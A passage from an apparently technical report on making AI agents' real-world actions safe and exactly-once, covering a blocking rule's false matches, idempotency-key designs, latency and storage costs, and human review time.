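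The same rule would also have matched about 250 writes that the tasks required, spread over 30 runs. In 23 of those runs, the agent had done nothing harmful, so the rule could only have hindered it. In a typical case, an agent empties a shopping cart, has an order rejected, and then needs to add the same product again. The researchers didn't run the rule live, and an agent might have found another way after a refusal. All the required writes involved the shopping app's cart, so the results are weak evidence about payments or email.

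The response to a blocked request can make a missing order look successful. *Agent-First Tool API* proposes that a service compute a key from selected details of each request and return the first result whenever the same key comes back within a set period, 24 hours by default. If an office orders one cartridge in the morning and another in the afternoon, and those details don't distinguish the two orders, the agent gets the first order's confirmation again and reports success, but the office receives only one cartridge.

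The design in *Stop Means Stop* (2026) refuses the second request with a visible error, which at least gives someone a chance to notice. It also lets developers name the intended effect in the key, for example by including the order number in a refund's key. If each order has its own number, a retry reuses the same key and a new order gets a new one. Whoever assigns the order numbers therefore decides which requests count as duplicates.

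### Delay, people and services without keys

Durable records slow each action. In Xu's tests on Windows, the typical action took about 91 milliseconds longer with full protection than in the simplest version, and the slowest 5% took at least 1.3 seconds longer. The delay hardly matters for an agent that sends a few invoices, but it could matter for one that handles thousands of small updates. Each action also added about 10 kilobytes of storage.

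Asking a person can settle cases that software can't, but LIMBO understates the time this takes because its operator knows everything. Averaged over all episodes, the agents used 0.6 minutes of human time without a remedy and 0.4 minutes with the guard.

However, the company running an agent usually can't add keys to another company's service. To test how well the harness could do without them, Li gave it information that no real harness has, including which requests were still in progress and would later take effect. Exactly-once success reached 87%. Nearly all the remaining duplicates were requests redelivered to services that didn't accept keys.
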